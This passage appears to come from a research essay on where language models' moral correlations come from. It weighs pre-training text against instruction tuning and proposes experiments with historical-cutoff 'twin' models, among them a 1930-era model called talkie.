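The last comparison is the most informative about mechanism, as long as other passages replace the missing ones and keep each wrong equally common. Schramowski and colleagues suggest manipulating a corpus in this general way. Yakura and colleagues propose a similar design for history. They would continue training two versions of the 1930 model towards 1950, and only one would learn about the Second World War. They also suggest a series of models with cut-offs from 1900 to 2000.

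Researchers would need text and survey data from the same place to test whether a model has learned about people as well as text. For example, they could train a model on Egyptian newspapers and compare its moral correlations with those among Egyptian survey respondents, after removing what the newspapers' co-mentions explain. If a match remained, the model might have learned how Egyptians' moral judgments correlate; otherwise, the newspapers would be enough to explain its resemblance to Egyptians.

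### Instruction tuning as another kind of text

Instruction tuning adds text that developers, hired raters and other models write or select. This text is far smaller than the pre-training corpus, but developers use it to shape how the model answers. Yu and colleagues found that instruction tuning selectively changes the arrangement of moral foundations.

GPT-5.5's tendency to comment on a moral question instead of taking a side probably comes from this stage. It did this in 94 of 300 initial attempts at Yakura and colleagues' question, so they had to restrict its answers. Web text is full of people taking sides on abortion and the death penalty, whereas developers often want an assistant to be even-handed. A chatbot's moral correlations may therefore match the preferences of a few companies better than those of any country or era.

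Levine and colleagues first tuned the chat version of talkie on material such as old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies, and trained it further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour less true to the period. A smaller version wrote in listicles after this process. Moral measurements of the chat version can't be attributed to pre-1931 text alone, so the base version is the better one to study.

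Researchers could also use the twins to test how much tuning matters, by tuning one copy of each on the old etiquette manuals and another on modern assistant conversations. If the two copies tuned on modern conversations had similar moral correlations despite their different pre-training, the tuning text would be the main influence. If each copy's correlations were instead closer to those of the other copy of the same base model, the pre-training corpus would be the main influence.
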